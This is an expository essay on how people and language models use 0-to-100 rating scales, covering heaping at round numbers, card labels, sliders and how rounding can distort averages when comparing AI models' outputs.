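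With the new card, the share of ratings at 85 fell from 15.3% in 1978 to 1.9%, while the share at 75 rose from 0.8% to 10.8%. One group of respondents rated the same politicians on both cards, three weeks apart. Where they gave a 75 on the new card, they tended to give 85, 70 or 60 on the old one. So for some of them, the same warm feeling got a score ten points higher on the old card. Weisberg and Miller had hoped to work out rules for converting scores between the cards, but they had too few cases. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean that a straight line converts one into the other exactly. Some of the mismatch presumably comes from people changing their minds.

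Weisberg and Miller concluded that the new card made the thermometer "a more interval measure". That is true in the sense that the ratings depended less on where the labels were placed. But the experiment didn't test whether the steps between ratings were equal, and spreading answers over more values doesn't make them equal. About 96% of the new ratings were still multiples of 5, and most of the exceptions, such as 49, 51 and 98, were right next to a label.

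The share of ratings at the three remaining labels, 0, 50 and 100, also rose, from 30% to 37%, almost entirely because of more ratings at 50. With the new card, 9% of respondents used only these three numbers, compared with 1% of those who later used the old card. For that 9%, removing labels had reduced a nine-point scale to a three-point one. Weisberg and Miller considered the clustering at 50 the main drawback. They still recommended the new card, but wanted interviewers to remind people that they could use any score between 0 and 100.

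### Lower averages and a confound

With the new card, all five politicians also had lower average ratings than in 1978, by between 4.5 points (Reagan) and 10.8 points (Carter), and the share of ratings above 50 fell from 63% to 46%. The order of the top three changed from Carter, Kennedy, Ford to Ford, Kennedy, Carter.

It is hard to tell how much of this the card caused. Weisberg and Miller had one group in the pilot study use both cards so that they could compare the new one with the old. But that group had already practised on the new card, which affected how they used the old one; 15% of their ratings on it missed the nine labels, against 4% in 1978. Weisberg and Miller therefore used the 1978 study as an extra control group, assuming that opinions of the five politicians had barely changed over the winter.

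This assumption looks doubtful for at least two of them. When people used the old card in the spring of 1979, they gave Carter an average of 57.4, well below his 64.4 in the 1978 study. Kennedy got 54.0, slightly less than with the new card. Habits carried over from the new card could explain these lower ratings, but so could a real loss of popularity.

The people who used both cards provide better evidence, because their ratings don't depend on who happened to be in each sample. They put 43% of their ratings above 50 with the new card and 58% with the old one. In 7% of cases, a person rated a politician below 50 on the new card and above 50 on the old, while the reverse happened in 1%. More often, a rating was exactly 50 on the new card and above 50 on the old (11% of cases, against 4% for the reverse). One plausible reason is that the old card offered a phrase for mild approval at 60, "a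 bit more warm or favorable than cold", and people without that phrase settled for the midpoint. But everyone used the new card first, so the order of the cards could also explain the difference.

Ratings alone can't show which card gives the truer average. Weisberg and Miller compared the ratings from each card with answers to a separate question about which of the five politicians respondents would be willing to vote for. People using the old card would vote for 16% of the politicians they rated at exactly 50 and 32% of those they rated from 55 to 60. On the new card, the figures were 25% and 46%. Weisberg and Miller took this as a sign that mildly warm ratings overstate support, especially on the old card. This is fairly weak evidence, because a person can like a politician a little and still not want to vote for them.

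### The same questions by telephone

People on the telephone can't see a card, so interviewers described only the two ends and the middle of the scale. This gave Weisberg and Miller another way to look at the effect of labels, partly because of a mistake in the 1978 study. Several interviewers overlooked the questions about the Democratic and Republican parties, so staff later phoned 227 people to get the missing ratings.

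In person, 96% of the ratings of the parties fell on the nine labelled numbers, compared with 72% by phone. The share of ratings at 75 was 0.8% in person and 8.5% by phone. The share at 85 was lower by phone (2.0%, down from 10.9%), and the share at 50 was higher (38%, up from 29%). Average ratings were about 3 points lower by phone for both parties.

In an earlier experiment in the spring of 1976, Robert Groves and Robert Kahn interviewed separate samples in person and by phone. The phone respondents, who had never seen the card, used 25 and 75 more often too. They also rated Ford at exactly 50 about one and a half times as often as the in-person respondents did. Weisberg and Miller concluded that people on their own think in terms of 25 and 75 rather than 15 and 85.

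Phone interviews differ from home interviews in more than the missing card, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the labels. But the 1978 calls help with the confound in the card experiment. Those respondents saw the nine-label card first and heard the three-label wording afterwards, the reverse of the order in the pilot study, and they still gave lower ratings without the extra labels. This makes it more likely that the labels themselves raise ratings, by an amount that could easily decide a close contest between two politicians.

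Phone and online respondents still use the scale differently in modern polls. The MassINC Polling Group asked people in Kentucky to rate politicians, including Donald Trump, from 0 to 100. Phone respondents mostly chose multiples of 5, while online respondents used many more points on the scale, though many of their answers were still 0 or 100.

### Health and probability scales

The EQ-VAS is a vertical 0-to-100 scale on which people rate their own health on the day they answer. Its ends are labeled as the worst and best health the person can imagine, with only numbers and small marks between them. If verbal labels were the only cause of heaping, answers should be spread fairly evenly along the scale.

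People's preference for tens apparently doesn't come from the numbers printed on the scale. Feng, Devlin and Herdman (2015), in *Assessing the health of the general population in England*, compared two versions of the scale in surveys of 7,294 and 996 adults. The older version had numbers printed at every ten and the newer one at every five. In both, answers clustered at the tens and to a lesser extent at the fives, and the two most common ratings were 90 and 80. If printed numbers attracted answers the way the thermometer's phrases did, the newer version should have shifted answers noticeably toward the fives, but eight of the ten most common ratings were the same in both. The comparison is only suggestive, because different people used the two versions, and the newer one also asked them to write their number in a box.

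The Health and Retirement Study interviews older Americans every two years and asks for the percent chance of events such as losing a job or leaving an inheritance. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, pooled the answers from 2002 to 2014. The average of 107 answers per person allows a closer look at where responses cluster.

Their counts for the question about living to at least 75 are typical. Of the people asked, 22% answered 50, 20% answered 0 or 100, and 39% gave some other multiple of 10. Only 1.4% gave a number that wasn't a multiple of 5. On average, 25 and 75 each drew about 4% of answers, while 5, 15, 85 and 95 drew about 1% each, and 35, 45, 55 and 65 about 0.25% each. The numbers 25 and 75 are popular here as well, even with no card to suggest them. It seems natural to read them as "one in four" and "three in four",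 and the 75s in the telephone interviews may have a similar origin.

About half the respondents also gave more precise answers below 25 and above 75 than in the middle, while only about 5% did the opposite. When asked the chance of having medical expenses above $8,000 in the next year, 7.1% of people gave a number that wasn't a multiple of 5, such as 2 or 97, and virtually all of these answers were outside the middle range.

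Finer distinctions near the ends of the scale make sense for probabilities, since a 1% risk and a 3% risk differ by a factor of three, whereas 51% and 53% are nearly the same. There's no equally obvious reason to distinguish a 97 from a 99 when rating a politician or a poem. Still, health ratings show a similar pattern. Shmueli (2005), in *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, found that scores ending in 0 became rarer further from 50 in more than 4,500 Israeli ratings.

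The piles at the middle and the ends vary much more from question to question. When asked for the chance that the stock market would rise over the next year, 33.5% of people answered 50, but only 2.1% did when asked for the chance of receiving $2,500 or more from other people over the next ten years. The share answering 0 or 100 ranged from 7.6%, on a question about the long-run returns of mutual funds, to 76.3%, on whether the person would leave any inheritance. All these questions used the same scale, so the scale alone can't explain the piles. A large pile at the ends may be sensible when many people know the answer, as with leaving an inheritance, and so may a large pile at 50 when hardly anyone does, as with the stock market. It is much harder to believe that a pile at 85 is sensible if it appears or disappears depending on a label.

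How coarsely someone rounds is also partly a lasting trait. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted respondents into seven groups, from those who answered nothing, through those who used only 0 and 100, to those who gave numbers like 37. Between one wave of interviews and the next, 41% to 44% stayed in the same group, and about 80% either stayed or moved to a neighbouring one. People with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests tended to round less. A 70 from one person can therefore be more exact than a 70 from another.

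### Sliders with and without marks

Surveys are limited as evidence about heaping because nobody knows how the answers would be distributed without it. Perhaps many people really do have health worth 90. Matejka, Glueck and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders*, avoided this problem by asking online workers to rate the blackness of 50 shades of grey. The shades ran from white to black in visually equal steps, so undistorted answers should have covered the slider evenly. Each person used one version of the slider and rated every shade four times. After exclusions, each version had between 53 and 67 people. The versions differed only in their markings, and the handle moved freely in all of them.

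On a plain line with no marks or numbers between its ends, answers still formed a small bump in the middle and large piles at the two ends. The black end got 10.9 times as many answers as it should have. That figure is inflated because differences between screens affect the darkest shades and because any click beyond the end of the line counted as the end. The bump in the middle can't come from a label or a round number, since the line had neither there.

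Adding five evenly spaced tick marks (short lines across the slider) produced a spike in answers at each one. The middle spike was more than 5.5 times the expected height. Making the ticks thinner or heavier hardly mattered, even when they were so faint that Matejka and colleagues had worried people wouldn't notice them. Printed labels without ticks produced lower, rounder spikes. With 21 ticks the spikes were smaller, but answers were still distributed much less smoothly than on the plain line.

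Answers also clustered at round numbers when a percentage above the slider's handle showed its current position. Spikes appeared at values such as 10%, 50% and 75%, although the line had no marks there and the slider otherwise looked exactly like the plain version. The effect seemed to differ a lot between people.

Marks on a slider don't always make answers heap around them. When the slider had alternating light and dark bands, with borders where 11 ticks would have been, answers were spread almost as smoothly as on the plain line, apart from a small spike in the middle. This surprised Matejka and colleagues, so they collected data from another 80 people and got similar results. They suggest that shading draws attention to the areas rather than the borders.

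In a second experiment, Matejka and colleagues gave people a percentage and asked them to mark it on the slider. On a slider with labels at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, people asked for 54 marked a point 1.65 too high on average, and people asked for 69 marked a point 2.91 too low. The 15-point gap between the two targets therefore shrank to about 10.4 points. Both groups placed their marks too far from the nearest label, and the same tendency appeared across the other designs. The way a scale is drawn can thus make its steps unequal even when people know exactly what number they want to give.

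### Sliders against typed numbers

Online surveys often let people type a number. Simas (2024), in *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses*, worked with the polling company YouGov to randomly assign people to answer the same 15 questions from 0 to 100 using either sliders or text boxes. Six questions asked for ratings of groups such as Democrats, union members and big business. The other nine asked people to estimate what percentage of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported each of three policies.

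People who typed their answers used an average of 7.96 different numbers across the 15 questions, and people with sliders used 11.09. Some of the extra variety may reflect finer judgments, but some may come from imprecise placement of the slider. Without a number display, a person who means 70 may well land on 68, an error that typing avoids.

Sliders also produced higher answers on nearly all the questions. Simas had expected partisans to push the slider toward whichever end favoured their own side, but answers rose almost regardless of party. She explains that people who type start from the low end of the range, while a slider makes them consider the high end as well. A pollster who switched from boxes to sliders between two surveys could therefore report a rise in warmth when feelings had not changed. This resembles the lower averages on the 1979 card, but random assignment makes it much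 clearer here that the format was responsible.

The estimates of policy support have correct answers, which Simas took from a large 2022 survey. Typed estimates were significantly less accurate than slider estimates on six of the nine questions. She suggests that sliders may therefore measure people's feelings more accurately too. That doesn't easily follow, because people's estimates tended to be too low, and any format that pushed answers upward would have improved them, whether or not it helped people express what they thought. Ratings of warmth toward big business have no correct answers to check against, so the same upward push could just as well be an error there.

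The slider group also did worse on an attention check, which told people to leave the box empty or the slider where it was. In the typing group 90% passed, compared with 60% in the slider group (78% if answers of 0 count as a pass). Simas thinks some people may have been unable to reset a slider after touching it. If so, some zeros recorded on sliders may be accidents rather than very cold feelings.

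### Numbers from language models

Language models' answers also cluster at round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer test questions and state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of questions, though only 79% of those answers were correct. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of each model's reports were still multiples of 5. These reports measure confidence that an answer is correct, not preference between answers, so they bear only indirectly on ratings of quality. Similar patterns appear when models grade text, though. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 rated summaries from 1 to 100,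 mostly gave scores between 70 and 100, and used 90 and 95 far more than neighbouring values. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade identical responses on scales that differed only in range. On an instruction-following test, switching from a 0-to-5 scale to a 0-to-100 scale moved 24% of the scores by more than a tenth of the range.

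## Why people round, and what rounding does to averages

When homeowners told a 2013 US survey how much they still owed on their mortgages, their answers clustered at round numbers. A credit bureau's records of mortgage balances from the same year formed a much smoother curve. Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017) compare the two in *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions* and conclude that the clustering comes from how people answer rather than from the debts themselves.

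Nobody keeps records of how much people like a senator or a poem, so ratings can't be checked the same way. Researchers instead have to reason from why people might round, because different reasons have different implications for the distance between one score and the next.

### Saving effort

The usual explanation for rounding is satisficing, or giving an answer that is good enough instead of working out the best one. Jon Krosnick, who applied the idea to surveys, expected people to satisfice more when a question is hard and less when they are able and motivated.

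Gideon and colleagues tested this on financial questions in two surveys, of 5,696 and 490 adults. They scored the roundness of each answer from 0 to 1, so that $3,233 gets 0, $3,230 gets 0.33 and $3,000 gets 1. In the larger survey, people who often checked their records while answering scored about 0.10 lower than similar people who never did. In the smaller one, people who took longer over a question rounded less. Answers about a single sum, such as a monthly pension, averaged 0.50 in the smaller survey, and answers that required adding up several sums averaged 0.78, but in the larger survey the averages were 0.76 and 0.79. People with better memories rounded slightly less, but quantitative reasoning and education made no clear difference. People chose for themselves whether to check their records, so the lower scores may reflect that careful people both check more and round less.

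If people round ratings for this reason, someone who says 70 would have said 68 or 73 with a little more thought. A 70 then covers 65 to 75, and an 80 covers 75 to 85. Rounding hides small differences, but the round numbers stay equally far apart if the unrounded ratings would have been linear.

Effort seems to explain rounding in ratings less well than rounding in reported bank balances. *Response heaping in interviewer-administered surveys* (Holbrook, Anand and colleagues, 2014) reports four studies with five kinds of question, including feeling thermometers. The researchers checked whether people rounded more under conditions that should encourage satisficing: when they were less able or motivated, when the question was difficult, or late in a long questionnaire. They also checked whether round answers came faster, were less accurate or predicted other things less well. For most kinds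 of question, they found little evidence that people rounded more under those conditions, and for some, round answers may reflect more thought. Gideon and colleagues think both sets of results can be right, because people may answer questions about attitudes differently from questions about money.

Simas's experiment also fits poorly with the idea that people round out of laziness. People who typed their ratings used fewer different numbers than people with sliders, but the two groups spent about the same time on each set of questions (39 and 44 seconds, not a significant difference). The answer format seems to have caused some of the rounding.

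### Being unsure

People may also round because they have nothing more exact to report. In *Dissecting Heaping in Response Data*, McMahon, Petersen and Rholes (2023) distinguish this from rounding because the answer is hard to work out. The number of seconds in a year has a definite value but is hard to calculate, so most people would settle for "about 30 million". Predicting next month's average petrol price takes little arithmetic, but nobody knows the price yet, so "about $3.50" is a more honest answer than $3.43.

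The data came from experiments in which people forecast inflation and gave a range around each forecast. A narrower range paid more if inflation fell inside it and nothing if inflation fell outside, so people had a reason to report how sure they were. In one dataset, with 17,328 decisions by 584 people, the average uncertainty for forecasts one period ahead was 0.20 percentage points when the forecasts were unrounded, and 0.23, 0.27 and 0.31 when they were rounded to multiples of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 points. A second dataset, with 1,808 people, had a similar pattern.

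These figures are correlations, and a careless person might give both a wide range and a round number. The link remained, though, after McMahon and colleagues controlled for economic literacy. Experiments that change uncertainty are better evidence. In *Uncertainty Causes Rounding*, Ruud, Schunk and Winter (2014) made a colour-detection task harder and got rounder answers, but McMahon and colleagues object that this raised difficulty and uncertainty together. McMahon and colleagues report that uncertainty also increases rounding when difficulty doesn't change. Dovern (2026) still describes causal evidence as missing from the literature, and has registered a randomized trial, *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, that will change people's uncertainty by giving them information about inflation. Dovern and Glas point out, in a paper with the same title, that researchers have rarely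 asked people why they round.

If people round because they are uncertain, a rating of 70 means "about 70", and the person has no view on whether 72 would be closer. The round numbers can still be equally far apart, as they can when people round to save effort, but more time or a better slider won't recover a finer answer. The range that "about" covers can also vary from item to item, since a voter may have a definite opinion of their own senator and a vague one of somebody else's. This uncertainty is one possible source of the discrimination thresholds described earlier, and because it can vary by item, a single threshold per person may be too simple.

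### Shmueli's curve

Shmueli rejects rounding as an explanation for his Israeli health ratings. He argues that people chose their numbers deliberately, and that we can infer the shape of the scale from the numbers they avoided.

In 1993 and 2000, interviewers showed 4,504 people aged 45 to 75 a vertical scale with a mark at every point, where 0 stood for health as bad as death and 100 for perfect health. (The scale continued down to −100 for states worse than death, but only ten people used that part.) Of the ratings, 89% ended in 0, 9% ended in 5 and 2% ended in another digit. The share ending in 0 was lower near the top of the scale. Of the ratings from 41 to 50, 98% were exactly 50, and of those from 51 to 60, 94% were exactly 60. From 91 to 100, only 76% were exactly 100, while 15% were 95 and 9% were numbers such as 92 or 97. The pattern remained when Shmueli controlled for age, education,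 sex, ethnic origin and economic status. He reasoned that if people were just rounding to the nearest ten, the share ending in 0 should be about the same all along the scale.

His explanation is that people judge their health as a gain or loss from a reference level, which they call 50. Near that level, 48 and 52 describe practically the same health, so people need a ten-point step to express a real difference. Near 100, each point represents a large change in health, so people use every number. A graph of ratings against health would be S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat towards the ends. The step from 98 to 100 would then represent a much bigger improvement in health than the step from 56 to 58.

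The data rule out uniform rounding, but they don't establish the curve. People may round more finely near the ends of the scale even if its steps are equal, just as a ruler can have millimetre marks only near its ends and still have centimetres of equal length.

People may have several reasons to give more precise numbers near the top of the scale. A 60-year-old with one bad knee may feel that 100, for perfect health, is false and 90 is too low, and so say 95. Smallman, Becker and Roese (2014), in *Preferences for expressing preferences*, found in five experiments that people make finer distinctions among things they like than among things they dislike. This would explain the pattern, and it fits Shmueli's data, where every rating from 1 to 10 was either 5 or 10. The Americans who reported the chance of future events also tended to round less near both ends. Giustinelli and colleagues describe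 this with different amounts of rounding in different parts of the scale, without a curve.

The American results are also evidence about why 50 might be special. Shmueli offered two reasons, that it is the midpoint and that Israeli schools usually treat it as the pass mark. He suggested looking for the same pattern in countries that use letter grades. Letter grades are common in American schools and the pattern appears there too, which favours the midpoint explanation, although the American questions were about probabilities rather than health.

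Even if the curve is real, it might not undermine the cardinal reading. Shmueli assumes that equal steps in the ratings are equal steps in value, so the curve describes how people value health. On that interpretation, the ratings are linear in how much people value their health, which is what they are supposed to measure, though not in how healthy people are. If the curve comes from the reporting function instead, averages of the ratings are distorted. We can't tell from the last digits of the ratings which explanation is right.

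So if people round to save effort or because they are uncertain, that gives no reason to think the round numbers are unequally spaced. Shmueli's explanation does give a reason, but his evidence for it is indirect.

### When rounding errors cancel

Suppose, then, that the scale is linear and people round to the nearest 10. Each rating is off by somewhere between −5 and +5. If all errors in that range are equally likely, their standard deviation is

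10 / √12 ≈ 2.9 points.

The same formula gives an error of 1.4 points for rounding to the nearest 5 and 14.4 for rounding to the nearest 50. The 2.9-point error from rounding to the nearest 10 is small compared with the usual differences between people. If true evaluations have a standard deviation of 25 points, rounding to tens increases it to about 25.2. If the rounding errors are independent, they add an uncertainty of about 0.3 points to an average of 100 ratings.

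This assumes that the errors are as often positive as negative, which requires the true values to be spread smoothly between the round numbers. A modest spread is enough. If the true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, rounding to tens shifts the average by at most 0.02 points, wherever the curve is centred. But with a standard deviation of 2, the shift can be as large as 1.5 points, and if every response has the same true value, it can reach 5.

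The shift from rounding can reverse a comparison between two models, for example when model X's responses are always worth 64 to the rater and model Y's are worth 56 or 66 equally often.

| | True value | Rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, every response | 64 | 60 | −4 |
| Y, half of responses | 56 | 60 | +4 |
| Y, other half | 66 | 70 | +4 |
| **X, mean** | **64** | **60** | **−4** |
| **Y, mean** | **61** | **65** | **+4** |

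X is 3 points better, but Y's average rating is 5 points higher. More ratings would only make the researcher more confident of the wrong answer. Pairwise comparisons wouldn't give the right answer either, since each model would win half of them. Rounding to the nearest 5 would give the right answer, because X would then average 65 and Y 60.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove a general version of this. Call the rating minus the true value the residual. If X is truly better, the averages come out in the wrong order whenever

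(mean residual of Y) − (mean residual of X) > (true lead of X).

In the example, the left side is 4 − (−4) = 8 and the right side is 3. Their proposition concerns five-point scales, and they assume that raters round up to the next whole number, so the residuals lie between 0 and 1. They chose this assumption because rounding to the nearest whole number would make the categories unequal. Rounding to the nearest ten on a 0-to-100 scale also makes them unequal, since 0 and 100 each cover only 5 points while every other multiple of ten covers 10.

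Rounding on a five-point scale can reverse a true lead of up to one point, a fifth of the range, while rounding to tens on a 0-to-100 scale can reverse a lead of up to 10 points, a tenth of the range. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales partly to avoid this problem. But a continuous scale helps only as far as raters use the numbers between the multiples of ten, since a rater who doesn't is in effect using an 11-point scale.

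Still, the example depends on model X being implausibly consistent. If the values of its responses were spread evenly from 59 to 69, 60% of them would be rated 60 and 40% would be rated 70, giving the correct average of 64. Spreading each of Y's two values over the same width also corrects its average, to 61. A test set with varied prompts and many raters will usually have this much variation, so rounding to tens is unlikely to change the result of many comparisons. It is more likely to do so when a few people rate near-identical answers to a few prompts.

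Rounding can also distort how ratings relate to other variables. Giustinelli and colleagues imagine two people who round to the nearest 25% when asked for their chance of living past age 75. If they believe their chances are 40% and 60%, both say 50%, and the 20-point difference disappears. Beliefs of 37% and 38% would instead be reported as 25% and 50%, turning a 1-point difference into 25 points. If the more optimistic person works longer hours because of that belief, a study of these two people would understate the effect of expected lifespan on work in both cases.

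Some people who used Weisberg and Miller's three-label card gave only 0, 50 and 100. If such a person values one response at 70 and another at 80 and picks the nearest of those numbers, the ratings are 50 and 100, so a 10-point preference counts as 50 points in the average. These errors can also cancel, but only if the true values are spread smoothly over a much wider range than rounding to tens requires. Even then, it takes about 25 times as many ratings to make the remaining error as small.

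### The pile at 50

This arithmetic doesn't apply to someone who answers 50 because they have no opinion. A neutral person who says 50 may be off by a few points, but someone who can't decide might settle on 30 or 80 after more thought, and someone who has never heard of the politician has no true rating for the 50 to approximate.

People who answer 50 because they have no opinion pull averages towards the middle, especially for unfamiliar things. Suppose that everyone who knows two politicians rates both of them 80, and everyone else answers 50. If 90% of people know the first and 40% know the second, their averages are 77 and 62, and the 15-point gap comes entirely from the difference in fame. If the people who know them rated both 20, the averages would be 23 and 38, and the less famous politician would look better liked. Similarly, a rater of language models might give 50 to every tax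 answer because they can't tell whether it is right. Such ratings would shrink the measured difference between two models on tax questions, and hiring more of these raters would not correct it.

Researchers can't delete all the 50s, because some are real evaluations. Letting people say "don't know" helps but may not be enough. When interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study asked about the chance that mutual funds would rise over the next year, 16% of people gave no number, and another 25% said 50. Giustinelli and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin that some people use 50 to mean "don't know." Researchers can't tell from a single 50 whether the person meant that, but they could find out with a follow-up question, such as whether the person feels neutral or can't judge.

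### Treating an answer as an interval

Giustinelli and colleagues propose handling ordinary rounding by replacing each answer with an interval, whose width they infer from the person's other answers. This method doesn't require the rounding errors to cancel.

First they work out how finely each person rounds, separately for each topic and separately for the middle of the scale (25 to 75) and the two tails. To count as rounding to the nearest 5 in the tails, for instance, someone needs two answers there that are multiples of 5 but not of 10, or one such answer plus one at least as fine on another topic. A single 85 isn't enough on its own. The rule is strict because an interval that is too narrow may not contain the person's real belief, while one that is too wide makes the conclusions vaguer than necessary.

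Then they centre an interval on each answer. Suppose someone answers four questions about personal finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85. This person seems to round to the nearest 5 in the tails (5 and 85) and to the nearest 10 in the middle (30 and 60), so the intervals are 2.5 to 7.5, 25 to 35, 55 to 65, and 82.5 to 87.5. The four answers average 45, but the beliefs behind them could average anything from 41.25 to 48.75.

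For models X and Y above, the interval for X's average is 55 to 65, which contains the true average of 64. The interval for Y's is 60 to 70, which contains the true average of 61. Because the intervals overlap, a researcher would conclude that either model could be better and would not mistakenly pick Y.

When everyone rounds to tens, however, two models' intervals separate only if one model leads by more than 10 points, and many real comparisons are closer than that. If prompts and raters vary, it is fairly safe to assume that true values are spread smoothly, and the ordinary average will usually be more informative. Intervals make more sense when true values may be bunched together.

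The method also needs many answers from each person. Even with an average of 107 answers per respondent, Giustinelli and colleagues couldn't fully classify 8% to 15% of people, depending on the topic. The method also assumes that the true value lies near the number reported. On the old thermometer card, some people gave an 85 to a politician they rated 75 on the new one, and an interval from 80 to 90 wouldn't include the 75. When a 50 means "don't know", the interval has to cover the whole scale to be safe.

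Researchers could instead ask for the interval directly. Giustinelli and colleagues prefer this if people round because they are unsure, and suggest letting respondents give either one number or a range. In *Capturing richer information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2021), people draw an ellipse along a continuous scale, and its width shows the range of responses they consider right. A rater who can only place an AI model's answer somewhere between 60 and 80 can then mark that range rather than choosing 70.

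## Tests of ratings against choices, gambles and rankings

Researchers can also test ratings by asking people about the same things in a different form. A ranking can only test the order of someone's ratings, while judgements about differences and choices between gambles also give evidence about the distances between them. When two methods give different results, either may be wrong.

### Rankings and votes

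Weisberg and Miller used their 1979 pilot study to check whether people prefer the politicians they rate higher. In the same interview, 62 people rated all five politicians on the old nine-label card and ranked them, which gives ten pairs per person and 620 in total. When someone rated one politician above another, the ranking put them in the same order 90% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

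That figure leaves out ties. Weisberg and Miller counted 85 pairs with equal ratings, which is about 14% of the 620, though they give the rate as 12%. So roughly 78% of all pairs had the same order in the ratings as in the ranking, 9% had the opposite order and 14% were tied in the ratings. Only 14 of the 62 people gave five different ratings, though all 62 produced a complete ranking.

The ranking surely brought out some preferences that rounding had hidden in the ratings. But the ranking question made it hard to express a tie, so it may also have recorded preferences that people didn't have. Of another 21 people, who rated everyone except Jerry Brown, 14 still ranked him fourth. Interviewers had asked whom they liked most, second, third and least, which left fourth place for anyone they hadn't mentioned.

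The earlier comparison with willingness to vote covered only ratings from 50 to 60, but the pilot study has figures for the whole scale. Over 93% of respondents with a single top-rated politician would vote for that person. Willingness fell quickly further down the scale.

| Rating | Would vote for the politician, new card | Would vote for the politician, old card |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 9% | 4% |
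| 50 | 25% | 16% |
| 55–60 | 46% | 32% |
| 65 | 70% | 50% |
| 70–75 | 70% | 68% |
| 80–100 | 84% | 87% |

The cards described 50 as "neither warm nor cold" or "no feeling at all", but it was a fairly negative sign of support. One reason may be that people compared the politicians with each other. Most people (72%) were willing to vote for exactly two of the five. People would usually vote for their second choice (87.5%) but rarely for their third (13%), so a lukewarm rating could belong to a third choice.

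On the new card, willingness rose by 45 percentage points between ratings of 50 and 65, but only 14 points between 65 and the top group. This doesn't mean that the steps near the middle are larger. Votes are yes or no, so the share of people voting yes changes fastest near the rating where most of them switch from no to yes, even if the scale is perfectly linear. Votes can therefore provide evidence for the order of the ratings and show roughly where support begins, but they don't test the distances between ratings.

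### Judging the size of differences

Researchers can learn about distances by asking people to compare differences. In *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, Reisenzein and Junge (2024) review a series of their own studies that did this. In one task, people saw two disgusting pictures, picked the more disgusting one and said how much more disgusting it was, using one of six answers from "just barely noticeably more" to "extremely more".

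The researchers used only the order of these six answers, but order can reveal a lot about spacing. Suppose picture B is more disgusting than A but less disgusting than C. If the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B, then B is in the lower half of the range from A to C. Comparing all three with further pictures narrows down B's position.

The model behind the method assumes that each picture evokes disgust of some intensity Ψ. When a person compares a and b, they perceive a difference of

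Δ = Ψ_b − Ψ_a + ε,

where ε is a random error. They answer "extremely more" if Δ lies above a certain threshold, and choose a weaker answer if it lies between two lower thresholds. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. A computer then finds the intensities and thresholds that make this person's answers most probable.

This procedure gives numbers for anyone, including a person whose judgements of difference are incoherent. Reisenzein and Junge therefore tested a condition that distances along a line must satisfy. For any four pictures,

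if a − b ≥ c − d, then a − c ≥ b − d.

With intensities of 90, 60, 40 and 20, for example, the gap between a and b (30) is larger than the gap between c and d (20), so the gap between a and c (50) must also be larger than the gap between b and d (40). The test allowed some inconsistency because people make mistakes. For each participant, the researchers simulated 10,000 runs by someone with the same intensities and error rate who followed the model. A participant who broke the condition failed if fewer than 5% of the simulated runs broke it at least as often.

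Participants also rated the same pictures or events directly, usually from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. If the difference scale and the ratings both have equal units, plotting one against the other should give a straight line, apart from noise.

| Emotion | Participants whose difference scale passed | Average correlation with direct ratings | Range across participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 97% | 0.80 | 0.43 to 0.92 |
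| Disgust | 81% | 0.81 | 0.18 to 0.96 |
| Surprise | 88% | 0.86 | 0.67 to 0.94 |
| Amusement | 71% | 0.88 | 0.52 to 0.98 |
| Relief | 74% | 0.78 | −0.18 to 0.96 |
| Disappointment | 97% | 0.80 | −0.36 to 0.96 |

The correlations cover only participants whose difference scales passed. The researchers used a second simulation to check whether noise alone could explain how far each of these participants' ratings strayed from a straight line. Noise was enough to explain this for 44% of them when they rated pleasure and 23% when they rated disgust. For each of the six emotions, most participants' ratings strayed further than noise alone could explain.

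Still, Reisenzein and Junge think most people's ratings are fairly close to linear. Most of the gap between the average correlation of 0.82 and a perfect 1 is noise, which averaging can remove. When people rated the same things twice, their two sets of ratings had an average correlation of only 0.79, and the difference scale's reliability was 0.95. With that much noise, even perfectly linear ratings would have a correlation of only about √(0.79 × 0.95) = 0.87 with the difference scale.

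However, a correlation can be high even when the relationship is curved. Numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a correlation of 0.97 with their own squares, and squaring was enough to reverse the earlier result for models A and B. The average correlation here is about 0.95 after adjusting for noise, so the relationship could be just as curved.

The difference scale is also an imperfect standard. Erratic participants pass the test more easily because their twins are erratic too. A bigger worry is that people who judge one picture "much more" disgusting may be thinking about how many times more disgusting it is. The scale would then measure the logarithm of disgust, and the test couldn't detect this because their answers would satisfy the condition just as well.

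### Whether the scale is logarithmic

Wodak (2018) argues in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?* that scales for pain and happiness may be closer to logarithmic than linear. On a logarithmic scale, each additional point multiplies the quantity by the same factor instead of adding the same amount. He notes that untrained people rate loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale. Pain also covers a vast range that would be hard to fit on a linear scale. If 0 means no pain and 10 means intolerable pain, then even a scratch should get a 1, yet agony is far worse than ten scratches. He adds that researchers would probably assume the steps were equal even if they weren't, just because the scale uses numbers.

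Wodak's main example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Patients reported their pain from 0 to 10 every minute during a colonoscopy. When they later judged the whole procedure, the worst moment counted for more than the total, which Kahneman called a bias. Wodak compares a real patient, whose reports peaked at 8 and added up to 68.1, with an invented one, whose reports peaked at 9 and added up to 27.2. If each additional point means ten times as much pain, the invented patient suffered more, and it isn't a mistake to remember that procedure as worse.

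This result requires a very uneven scale, though. If the steps up to 8 are all equal, the step from 8 to 9 has to be worth about 42 of them before the invented patient has the larger total. Kahneman's conclusion requires only that the steps not be wildly unequal. The scratch argument is also weaker than it seems, because a person using a linear scale could round a scratch down to 0.

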